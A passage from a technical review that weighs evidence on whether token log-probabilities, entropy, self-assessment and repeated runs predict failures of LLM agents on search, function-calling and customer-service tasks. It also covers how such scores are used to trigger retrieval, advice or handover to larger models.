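These figures understate how well the score ranks answers. So few answers were correct that even a perfect ranking would give the top tenth an accuracy of only 73%. The actual top tenth contained about a third of all the correct answers, more than three times what a random tenth would contain on average. Across five combinations of models and documents, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, similar to the results for function calls. An operator still couldn't rely on the top tenth, because three quarters of its answers were wrong.

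The results also depend on the grader. When Lee and colleagues instead graded answers by word overlap with the reference, AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.72. A faulty prompt also made the Llama model's answers to the technical questions far too long, with a median of 45 words compared with about two in the reference. Lee and colleagues later regenerated those answers, so part of the data behind the 0.208 is out of date. AUROC for the technical questions was 0.65 with the faulty prompt and 0.60 with the corrected one, so the fault does not explain the weak result.

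The study scores final answers that a model wrote from memory. A model can be uncertain about a fact and still write a good query to look it up, so these results provide little evidence about whether the score can identify a bad search.

### No direct test on search queries

No one appears to have published a test of whether the log-probability of an agent's query predicts which pages the query finds, or whether the log-probability of an extraction instruction predicts which facts it retrieves. According to Lin and colleagues, researchers developed existing uncertainty methods almost entirely for single-turn question answering.

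One obstacle is the lack of labels for single actions. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) studies the queries that two search agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, write while working on a question. Nobody had judged which documents were relevant to these queries, so the paper estimates query quality with predictors from search-engine research. These estimates do not use the query's log-probability.

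Such predictors are weak. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how well five of them predicted how much the top two retrieved documents improved a model's answer. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.20, depending on the predictor and the search engine. The researchers also propose using the model's perplexity on the retrieved text and on its answer, but not on the query.

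*Know Before You Fetch* (2026) comes closer to testing this, but it scores an answer the model gives before searching. Low confidence in that answer predicted that a first retrieved passage would help, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For predicting whether going from one passage to five would help, confidence was near chance, at 0.44 to 0.58. Confidence in the answer therefore gives some indication of whether the model needs to search, but it doesn't measure the quality of a query.

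*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by tracking token entropy while an agent learns to search. Most tokens became nearly certain during training, but some stayed uncertain, especially in groups of steps that the paper associates with failure. This suggests a link between uncertainty and poor steps, but the paper does not compare any query's score with the pages that query found. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on rewriting search queries, warns that perplexity may be a poor guide to whether users engage with the results, but it argues this in support of its own method and does not measure it.

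The score can be tested directly on agents that search a fixed collection. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used a benchmark that lists the documents sufficient to answer each question, so they could check whether an agent had found one. A researcher could sample several queries from the same state, run them all, and measure how often a query that finds a listed document has a lower score than one that doesn't. Comparing queries from the same state matters because hard questions may produce both higher scores and more failed searches, which would inflate an AUROC pooled across questions.

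### One right call, many good queries

Function calls are an easier test than queries because when probability is spread over several calls, some of them are usually wrong. If only one call is right and the model's probabilities are accurate, the probability of a call equals its chance of being correct, so total NLL ranks calls by their risk of error. Mean NLL does the same if all the calls have the same length.

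When an agent could write any of several good queries, its chance of success is the sum of their probabilities, so each probability can be small even if success is likely. If an agent has twenty good queries with probability 0.0475 each, its risk of writing a bad one is 5%, but every good query has a total NLL of 3.05 nats.

Function calls give the model less freedom than open-ended answers do. In data from Ye and colleagues, ten sampled calls formed an average of 3.4 groups with different meanings, compared with 6.4 for ten answers to Natural Questions. The model can phrase search queries as freely as those answers, and queries with different meanings can be equally useful. A search engine may also return the right page for a clumsy or misspelled query, whereas one wrong argument makes a function call fail. The AUROC of 0.71 for mean NLL on function calls is therefore more likely to be too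 high than too low as an estimate for search queries, although it could be higher or lower with larger models.

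## Does the score predict success over a whole task?

A wrong function call doesn't always ruin a task, because the agent may notice the error and correct it. A series of sensible calls can still end in failure. Most benchmarks check only the final outcome, so researchers have to combine the scores of many actions into one number before they can test whether it predicts success on a whole task.

### Four ways to combine the actions

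A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and results in one attempt at a task. Suppose the four actions in one trajectory have uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.10, while all four actions in another have a score of 0.25. The first trajectory looks more certain when judged by its mean score (0.20 against 0.25), its first action or its last action, but less certain when judged by its highest score (0.60 against 0.25). In papers that measure confidence instead of uncertainty, using the highest uncertainty score is called taking the minimum, because it picks the least confident action.

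Each rule reflects a different assumption about how tasks fail. The mean fits tasks where every action matters equally, and the minimum fits tasks where the lowest-scoring action decides the outcome. Using the first action makes sense if success depends on understanding the request, and using the last makes sense if the agent has the most information at the end.

Multiplying the confidence of each step can give the wrong chance of success for the whole task, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a task has two steps, and both succeed only if the same hidden coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% is right for each step, so the product is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. Lin and colleagues also measured step success in ALFWorld, a text-based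 game, and found that successful steps tended to follow successful steps. Multiplying the average success rates therefore underestimated how often an agent got through a long run of steps without an error.

### Failures from outside the model

Oh and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as a product with two factors for each turn, one for the agent's action and one for what comes back:

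$$P(\text{trajectory}) = P(\text{request}) \prod_{i=1}^{T} \pi(a_i \mid s_{i-1})\; P(o_i \mid a_i, e_i).$$

Here $o_i$ is the reply from the tool or the user, and $e_i$ is the state of the environment, including its databases. The agent's model supplies only the first factor in each pair. If a customer gives the wrong order number or a database returns an outdated record, every action that follows can be a likely and reasonable response to false information. The score would then be low throughout the task even though the task fails.

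A tool's reply enters the agent's context, so an error message can change the probabilities of later actions. Those probabilities reflect how the agent reacts to the reply, but they don't measure whether the reply is true.

### GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as customer-service agents

In τ²-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that read and change records. Oh and colleagues ran two models once on each of 114 retail tasks, such as returning or exchanging an order, and 114 telecom tasks, such as restoring a phone's mobile data. They averaged each action's mean NLL over the trajectory and did the same with token entropy. For stated confidence, they asked the agent at every turn for the probability that its current response was correct, and averaged the answers. The table gives the AUROC of each measure.

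| Agent and tasks | Success rate | Mean NLL | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The highest figure for mean NLL, 0.645, is the least reliable because Kimi-K2.5 failed only four telecom tasks. With so few failures, the figure for a useless score would have a standard error of about 0.15, compared with about 0.05 in the other three rows. GPT-4.1's telecom result is therefore probably better than chance, and its retail result may be too, but Kimi-K2.5's retail result gives no sign that mean NLL is useful.

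Plots of average uncertainty over the course of a task did not separate successes from failures either. On telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of failed attempts. Oh and colleagues argue that averaging does not account for what an action is for. Asking the customer a question or looking up a record can reduce uncertainty about the task, but averaging treats it like any other action.

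### Twelve scores on twenty combinations

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) reports a broader test with five models: gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. Each model attempted 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and three sets of tasks from τ²-bench (50 airline, 114 telecom and 114 retail). Success rates across the twenty combinations of model and dataset ranged from 5% to 80%. The agents wrote their actions as plain text so that token probabilities were available for every model. The score covered only the tokens of the tool call or message, not the reasoning before it.

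For each action, they computed the probability of the whole text, the geometric mean token probability, and a measure based on the entropy of the five most likely tokens. The geometric mean ranks single actions exactly as the mean NLL does. They combined each measure over the trajectory using the four rules, which gave twelve scores and a total of 240 results.

Of these 240 AUROCs, 91 were below 0.5, which means the agent tended to be more confident when it failed. Most of them could be noise, but 21 had a 95% confidence interval entirely below 0.5. If all the scores were useless, we would expect only about six. Fifteen of the 21 were on telecom tasks and five on airline tasks.

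Averaging the published results for the geometric mean over the five models shows how much depends on the dataset and the rule.

| Rule | Function calling | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Mean of all actions | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Least confident action | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Last action | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

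The mean, which Oh and colleagues also used, was the best rule for function calling and the worst for airline and telecom tasks. Results for individual models varied even more. For gpt-4o-mini, the score of the least confident action had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Discarding the telecom attempts with the lowest scores would leave a lower success rate than discarding attempts at random. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the probability of the whole action had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all actions and 0.23 when taken from the first action alone.

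An AUROC of 0.24 is still informative, since reversing the score would raise it to 0.76. But the same reversal would lower the retail result from 0.72 to 0.28, so an operator would need attempts with known outcomes, from the same model and the same kind of task, to decide whether to reverse the score.

More elaborate weighting did not solve the problem. SAUP, an earlier method, gives more weight to the uncertainty of some steps, such as those where the agent seems to be drifting away from the task. Bouchard and Chauhan tried several weightings inspired by SAUP, and each averaged an AUROC of about 0.43 on the customer-service tasks. They had to adapt the method to their data, so this is not a test of SAUP itself.

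### Why failed attempts can look confident

Failed attempts are often longer. On airline tasks, MiniMax-M3 averaged 19 turns when it failed and 12 when it succeeded, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 21 and 13. On these tasks, the mean rule did worst for the same two models, with AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.17. A stuck agent may repeat earlier calls and messages. Repeated text has a low NLL, so a long series of such actions would make a failing agent look confident on average.

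Bouchard and Chauhan did not test this explanation, and it can't account for every case. On telecom tasks, gpt-4o-mini's failed attempts were slightly shorter than its successful ones (14 turns against 16), but the mean rule still had an AUROC of only 0.37.

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in another model, Qwen3.5-27B. The probability of the model's text had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail tasks. The riskiest step identified in each failed attempt was usually highly repetitive, with an average of 0.981 on the paper's repetition measure. This fits the explanation, but it would be stronger evidence if the paper also gave the average for successful attempts. The paper's main comparison gives an AUROC of 0.547 for the same model on τ²-bench as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the two low figures unless the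 score did extremely well on telecom tasks or the set-ups differed.

### Asking the agent whether it succeeded

Bouchard and Chauhan also had each model judge its own work. The model read the transcript up to its last action, together with the company policies and tool descriptions it had worked with. In one version, it answered True or False when asked whether it had completed the task, and the score was the probability it gave to True. In the other, it guessed Yes or No and stated the probability that the guess was right. A "No" with a probability of 0.8 counted as 0.2 confidence in success.

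Each version needs one extra call to the model. Stated confidence works with any model, while the first version needs the probability of a single token, which some providers don't return.

The probability of True worked well on function calling, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85, but its AUROCs on airline tasks ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Model capability did not explain this range, since Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks but had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66. Calibration also varied widely, with expected calibration errors from 0.05 to 0.56 across the two versions.

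### Repeating the task and comparing the attempts

Another approach is to run the whole task several times and see whether the agent does the same thing. Bouchard and Chauhan ran the agent three more times on each task at a temperature of 0.7 and compared each run with the original greedy one.

They compared actions in four ways: by the type of the first action, the set of action types, how often each type occurred, and the order of the actions. If one attempt uses an order lookup, a refund and a message, and another uses a lookup, an exchange and a message, the two attempts share two of four types, so their sets have an agreement of 0.5. None of these measures includes the actions' arguments, so a refund for the right order and one for the wrong order count as the same action. Comparing first actions was nearly useless on customer-service tasks because almost every attempt began with a message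 to the customer.

They also compared the final messages, using an entailment model to look for contradictions. Finally, they used another language model, Gemini Flash-Lite, to classify whether two transcripts reached the same outcome. They checked its classifications of 1,365 pairs against the benchmark's databases. It was correct for 88% of the pairs it classified as equivalent, and it identified 93% of the pairs that were equivalent.

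Agreement can also mean that an agent keeps failing in the same way. Across the customer-service tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both attempts succeeded, 22% where only one did, and 40% where both failed. This is a serious problem for weak agents. When gpt-4o-mini completed only 11% of telecom tasks, the judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34.

Most of the cost comes from the three extra attempts, while the judge adds about $0.002 per task. Measuring consistency through repeated attempts is possible on a benchmark, which can restore its database before each one, but an agent working for real customers can't issue the same refund four times.

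Resampling single actions takes less computation and is safer than repeating the whole task, but it gave a weaker signal. For gpt-4o-mini on airline tasks, the researchers kept each transcript fixed and sampled the next action five times at each of 647 points, without carrying out any of the samples. The best AUROC was 0.588, based on only 12 successes and 38 failures. Repeating the whole task also shows whether different actions lead to different outcomes, but each attempt involves a new conversation with the simulated customer, so some of the variation may come from the customer and not the agent.

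### How choosing the best variant affects the comparison

Bouchard and Chauhan compared the methods by taking the best-performing variant of each one for every combination of model and dataset, then averaging the results. The last column below averages their published figures using the same variant of each method throughout.

| Method | Extra work per task | Variants | Best variant each time | Same variant throughout |
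|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 12 | 0.628 | 0.54 |
| Self-assessment | One call | 2 | 0.691 | 0.64 |
| Agreement of actions | Three attempts | 4 | 0.705 | 0.66 |
| Agreement of final messages | Three attempts, six small-model checks | 1 | 0.603 | 0.60 |
| Judged agreement | Three attempts, three calls | 1 | 0.686 | 0.69 |

Picking the best variant after seeing the results makes any method with several variants look better than it is, because some variants do well by luck. The intervals imply a standard error of roughly 0.05 for combinations with enough data. If twelve useless scores had independent errors of that size, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.58 on average. The effect is smaller here because the real scores are related, but an operator still can't know in advance which variant will do best.

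The variants in the last column are the mean NLL of the first action, the probability of True, and the set of action types. The mean NLL of the first action did best overall among the token-probability scores, so even its 0.54 reflects a choice made after seeing the results. With the mean rule, the mean NLL averaged 0.48, which is no better than guessing. Judged agreement is the strongest method in the table at 0.69, and it has only one variant, so no choice between variants could have raised that figure.

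A much simpler measure, which counts the agent's turns and treats long attempts as likely failures, did nearly as well as judged agreement on the customer-service tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.68 for judged agreement, 0.64 for the set of action types and 0.59 for the probability of True. Lin and colleagues similarly report that, in their own experiments with four models, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

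Most of the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance. Eight of the twenty combinations had fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures, and their intervals typically extended 0.17 on either side of the estimate. On airline tasks, the best agreement measure beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B.

The study also has no web-browsing tasks, which Bouchard and Chauhan recommend testing next. A customer-service agent fills in structured calls and follows a policy, while a research agent writes open-ended queries and can usually search again after a bad one. The results show that a score can reverse direction between domains, but not which rule would work for a research agent.

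### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

Scoring each action separately leaves out how much that action depended on earlier choices. Suppose an agent is equally likely to search for Jørn Utzon or Eero Saarinen, then always opens the encyclopedia entry for the architect it searched for. The choice of entry has an entropy of 0.69 nats at the start of the task, because the agent is equally likely to open either one, and zero after the search.

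UProp, the method that Duan and colleagues propose, measures these two parts separately. For the action $a_t$ at step $t$ of a task $x$,

$$H(a_t \mid x) = H(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1}, x) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(a_t; a_i \mid a_{i+1:t-1}, x).$$

The first term is the intrinsic uncertainty, which remains when all the earlier decisions are known. The sum is the extrinsic uncertainty, which comes from those decisions. Each term in the sum is a mutual information, like the one that measured how much knowing a reasoning trace reduces uncertainty.

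To estimate the two parts, UProp runs the full task ten times. At every step of each run, it samples ten decisions, carries out one and continues from there. This avoids exploring every possible history, but still requires a hundred sampled decisions for each step of the task.

UProp estimates inherited uncertainty from how much the chosen decision differs from the others sampled at the same step. It doesn't run those other decisions, but assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. Because the estimate doesn't depend on what happens later, a bad choice that the agent soon corrects counts as much as one that ruins the task. UProp compares decisions by matching their text, so two wordings of the same query can look like different decisions. The inherited part made up most of the total in later steps, as expected from a formula that adds a term for every earlier step.

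Duan and colleagues tested UProp on three benchmarks, and their main comparison covers five models on two of them. AgentBench-OS has 144 tasks on a Linux system, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that the agents answered by searching Wikipedia. The table gives the average AUROCs, using perplexity in place of the mean NLL.

| Method | AgentBench-OS | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.575 |
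| Entropy from sampled decisions | 0.748 | 0.593 |
| UProp | 0.771 | 0.628 |

The researchers averaged each measure over the same ten attempts, so the results for perplexity use far more data than an operator would get from a single attempt. On StrategyQA, the results for perplexity ranged from 0.500 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.698 for Gemma-2-27B.

The evidence that including inherited uncertainty helps is weaker than it first appears. Removing it from UProp lowered the AUROC on AgentBench-OS by 4 to 7 percentage points, to an average of 0.718. But plain entropy, which also ignores inherited uncertainty, averaged 0.748, only about two points below the full version of UProp.

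Ma and colleagues later ran UProp on τ²-bench, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and the look-up benchmark GAIA. Its average AUROC was 0.588 for Qwen3.5-27B, 0.595 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.721 for Gemma4-26B, compared with 0.566, 0.596 and 0.712 for the probability of the agent's text alone. UProp's extra sampling therefore raised average AUROC by at most about 0.02 for these models.

The paper's own method, RUPA, links related steps in a graph and passes uncertainty along the links. It links steps when, for example, an action repeats an earlier one or follows an error message. RUPA averaged 0.656, 0.645 and 0.780 for the same three models, the best result for each. Since it also uses features of the agent's behaviour, the improvement does not come from token probabilities alone.

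The GAIA results are the closest to a test on a research agent. The AUROC for the probability of the agent's text was 0.611 for Qwen3.5-27B, 0.534 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.854 for Gemma4-26B. A score based on token probabilities can therefore be nearly useless for one model and a good guide for another on the same benchmark.

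## Using the score to decide when to search or seek help

An uncertain agent could run another search, ask a stronger model for advice or start the task again. Each response takes time and helps only if it changes the outcome. A score that predicts failures well can therefore still be a poor trigger, because the response may be unable to fix those failures.

### An accurate alarm that gains nothing

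*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives a toy example in which half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A score that reflects only whether a task is hard predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.90.

Suppose an operator uses this score on 100 tasks and restarts the agent after every alarm. The alarm goes off on all 50 hard tasks. About five of these would have succeeded without a restart, and about five succeed with one, so the restarts gain nothing. A restart would usually fix the five or so failures on easy tasks, but the alarm never goes off on those.

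Real coding agents behave somewhat like this. Shi and Assunção studied seven models on 500 software problems. The share of other models that failed a problem predicted whether a given model would fail it with an AUROC of 0.92, without any information about the attempt. Classifiers that read the text of the agent's first 20 steps reached only 0.62 to 0.63, and they added nothing measurable to predictions based on the problem's difficulty and which model was running.

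Help can also turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

where $p$ is the failure rate without help, $r$ is the share of failures that help repairs, and $d$ is the share of successes that it spoils. Help is worthwhile only if $p$ is greater than $d/(r+d)$.

A small model trained to predict failure reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, even the best version of this intervention left one agent's success rate unchanged at 70.3%, lowered a second's from 57.0% to 54.7%, and lowered a third's from 64.0% to 38.5%. In a separate test, the second agent's success rate was 51% with the trained model's alarms and 49% with random alarms at the same rate, so accurate prediction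 made little difference.

The same interventions helped slightly in ALFWorld, where agents usually failed. In a 50-task pilot, one agent failed 89% of the time, and help turned 12% of its failures into successes but 56% of its successes into failures. At those rates, help raises the overall success rate only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, as this one did. In the full test, the best intervention raised that agent's success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

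### Handing uncertain actions to a larger model

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had a small model reason and write an action, and had a larger model redo the step if the action's mean NLL was above a threshold. They set the threshold on 100 practice attempts so that the larger model would take over about five times per attempt.

In ALFWorld, the small model succeeded in 68.3% of 400 attempts on its own and in 80.8% when GPT-5.2 took over at steps chosen using the score. When GPT-5.2 took over at random steps, the success rate was 77.0%. Random handovers therefore account for 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained, and using the score to choose the steps accounts for the other 3.8, which is only about 1.3 standard errors. The more convincing evidence is that handovers based on the score led to higher success rates than random ones for every pair of models in both environments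 tested.

Handovers based on the score also tended to come later in an attempt than random ones, because the small model became less certain as a failing attempt went on. Later steps have longer contexts, which cost more to process, so the full test cost $16.25, compared with $14.15 for random handovers. The actions were short game commands, so these results may not apply to search queries.

### Asking for guidance when entropy is high

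*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a similar idea on web agents that search and visit pages. The trigger is step entropy, the average token entropy over everything the agent writes at a step, including its reasoning. When step entropy is high, a larger model reads the history, consults a collection of past mistakes and writes advice. If the agent was about to give its final answer, it can then revise that answer or keep searching.

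The thresholds come from successful and failed attempts at 170 training questions. A larger model marked the wrong steps in the failed attempts, and every step of a successful attempt counted as correct. A logistic regression fitted to these steps estimates the probability of an error at each level of entropy. The fit was repeated on 1,000 random resamples of the steps, each time recording the entropy at which an error becomes 50% likely. The agent never gets advice when its entropy is below the middle 95% of these values and always gets it when its entropy is above that range. Within the range, the chance of advice rises steadily from zero to one. After each piece of advice, the agent takes one step without any.

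For the eight-billion-parameter agent, step entropy separated right from wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.62 before the final answer and 0.72 at the final answer. Advice raised this agent's average accuracy across four benchmarks from 32.2% to 41.5%, and raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's from 37.8% to 45.3%.

The table compares ways of deciding when to give the smaller agent advice. The times are averages per question.

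| Trigger | GAIA accuracy | GAIA time | XBench accuracy | XBench time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 29.1% | 67 s | 25.6% | 51 s |
| Every opportunity | 38.8% | 330 s | 36.4% | 300 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 decides | 39.5% | 371 s | 36.6% | 315 s |
| Step entropy | 36.9% | 128 s | 37.2% | 144 s |

The entropy trigger took less than half as long as constant advice, at about the same accuracy. Claude was a weak comparison because it asked for advice at more than 90% of its checks, nearly the same as the constant rule.

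The comparison lacks a random trigger that gives advice as often as entropy does, so it is unclear whether entropy triggers advice at the right steps or whether a few pieces of advice are enough at whatever steps they are given. When Zhang and colleagues varied the thresholds and the spacing between pieces of advice, accuracy on GAIA rose to 43.0% with about two pieces per question and hardly improved beyond six.

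### Deciding how much to retrieve

In *Know Before You Fetch*, a model answers each question from memory, and its confidence is the mean log-probability of that answer. A policy then uses this confidence to decide whether to keep the answer or have the model read one or five retrieved passages. The study compares this policy with the best one that ignores confidence, under the same limit on average passages per question. A policy that ignores confidence might, for example, have the model read one passage for a random half of the questions.

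A confidence-based policy beats random allocation only if the questions it selects gain more from retrieval than the average question. With a limit of half a passage per question, the policy beat random allocation by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points in all seven combinations of model, dataset and document source.

With larger budgets, the benefit of the confidence-based policy depended on how often retrieval did harm. When an eight-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions with five Wikipedia passages, retrieval changed 14.7% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.2% from right to wrong. Choosing perfectly between no passages and five for each question would therefore beat always reading five by 13.2 points. With a limit of two passages per question, the confidence-based policy scored 5.1 points higher than the best simple policy. When the passages instead came from a small set that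 usually contained the answer, reading five changed only 3.7% of answers from right to wrong, and the policy's advantage fell to 1.1 points.

Confidence predicted whether a first passage would help (AUROC 0.63 to 0.74) much better than it predicted whether going from one passage to five would help (0.44 to 0.58). This is probably because the value of more passages depends on what the first one contained, and confidence was measured before the model read it. The search system's similarity scores were better than confidence at predicting whether going from one to five would help in two of the seven combinations, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61.

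Answering from memory first also takes time. On the trivia questions, the eight-billion-parameter model took 107 milliseconds to do this, while retrieving and reading one Wikipedia passage took 132. A policy that chooses between no passages and one would have to skip retrieval for about 81% of questions to save any time. Among policies that took equally long, confidence still helped in only three of the seven combinations. The study did not test the mean NLL of a search query, which adds no such delay.

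### Rewarding confident queries in training

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, used query confidence to train a search agent, not to trigger help while it works. They define confidence as the lowest probability of any token in the agent's search queries during one attempt, including the tags that mark the start and end of each query. If the least likely token across three queries has a probability of 0.3, the attempt's confidence is 0.3.

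An attempt that includes searches earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and its confidence is above a threshold, while an attempt without searches needs only a correct answer. All other attempts earn 0. The researchers started from a three-billion-parameter model that could already search, because training from scratch with this reward did not produce effective searching.

Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference was 0.341 with a threshold of 0.2, 0.344 with 0.4 and 0.336 with 0.6. The same extra training with a reward for correct answers alone gave 0.309, at least 0.027 lower than with any of the three thresholds. The differences between the thresholds are too small to show that 0.4 is the best choice.

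Wu and colleagues also report that under-searching fell from 42.04% to 34.71%. They measured this as the share of steps without a search where the agent's answer differed from GPT-4o's, as judged by another model. This is an error rate, so it could fall because the agent searched when it needed to or because it reasoned better. Over-searching, where the agent could have given the same answer without the search, fell only from 21.10% to 19.89%.

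The control supports the claim that the new reward improved training, although the results appear to come from one training run per reward. The control does not show that queries with higher confidence find better pages. The reward also teaches the model to give its queries higher probabilities, so confidence can rise even if the queries don't improve. A useful further control would withhold the reward from the same number of correct attempts, chosen at random.

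Some evidence comes from before this training, when the researchers sampled five answers per question from four search agents and compared attempts with higher and lower query confidence. On four datasets, the more confident group was more accurate in ten of sixteen comparisons and tied in the other six. However, the less confident attempts may simply have needed more searches, since the lowest token probability tends to fall as an agent writes more query tokens. If each token independently has a 2% chance of falling below 0.4, one ten-token query stays above the threshold 82% of the time and three such queries do so 55% of the time.

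### Log-probabilities in a monitor

A monitor can combine the score with information about how the stages of a task depend on one another. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) presents one for four agents that prepare insurance data, model the risk, review the work and explain the result. The monitor converts each agent's mean log-probability into a chance of success, using a curve meant to be fitted to earlier runs. A Bayesian network, which models the dependencies between stages, then combines these into a chance of success for the whole workflow.

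The monitor's average certainty for the workflow barely changed when the researchers corrupted the data in 20 ways. It fell from 0.601 to 0.583 for agents running on Qwen2.5 and stayed at 0.73 for agents running on Llama 2, although the insurance models' prediction errors rose clearly in both cases. The Llama 2 agents had the highest certainty of the three models tested but detected only 45% of the corrupted datasets, while the Qwen agents detected 90%. Custers and Aslansefat say that the monitor tracks uncertainty through the workflow and does not prove that the output is correct.

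Adding other features to a confidence score doesn't always help. *Know Before You Fetch* combined answer confidence with question length, early token entropy, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. Overall, the combination was no better than confidence alone at predicting when the first retrieved passage would help. All four features were available before retrieval, so none of them described the passages.

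### How to validate a threshold

An operator should set the threshold for each model separately and check it again after changing the model or its sampling settings. In *ExpSeek*, the 32-billion-parameter agent needed a much higher threshold than the smaller agent. At steps before the final answer, the larger agent could receive advice only once step entropy reached 0.877 nats, while the smaller agent always received it above 0.413 nats.

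An operator who uses the score should also set a separate threshold for each type of action. Even within the smaller agent, the range was 0.314 to 0.413 nats for earlier steps and 0.225 to 0.257 for final answers, and DualSpec already treats searches and page visits differently. The 50% crossing point also depends on how many wrong steps the practice data contain, so a threshold set on unusually hard tasks may trigger too often on ordinary ones.

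The tokens included in the score must stay the same too. On 2,411 ALFWorld steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as right or wrong, Piatrashyn and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.684 for the mean NLL of the action and 0.616 for that of the reasoning. A threshold set for one would be meaningless for the other. The length of the reasoning should also stay similar. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) warns that long reasoning can push the score of a poor action below the threshold for getting help.

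After fixing these choices, an operator can select a threshold on one set of tasks and test it on another. *Know Before You Fetch* measured how much accuracy fell between the two sets. In one case, it fell by 2.6 percentage points when the researchers chose a single threshold using 120 questions, and by 0.5 points when they used 960.

The agent should run with the trigger on during both stages, because help at one step changes the states that follow. Farzaneh and Simeone do this for every candidate setting. They keep only settings that pass a statistical test for both a minimum success rate and a maximum share of steps handed to the larger model. The chosen setting then has at most a 10% chance of breaking either limit, but only if later tasks come from the same distribution as the test tasks.

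The final test should compare the trigger with no help, help at every step, and help at random steps at the same rate. It should measure total cost and success on the whole task, since declining uncertain function calls, for example, also blocks many that would have worked. If the score's true advantage over random handovers is 3.8 points, as in the ALFWorld result, the test would need about 1,800 independent attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for both versions would reduce that number, because differences in task difficulty would affect both equally.
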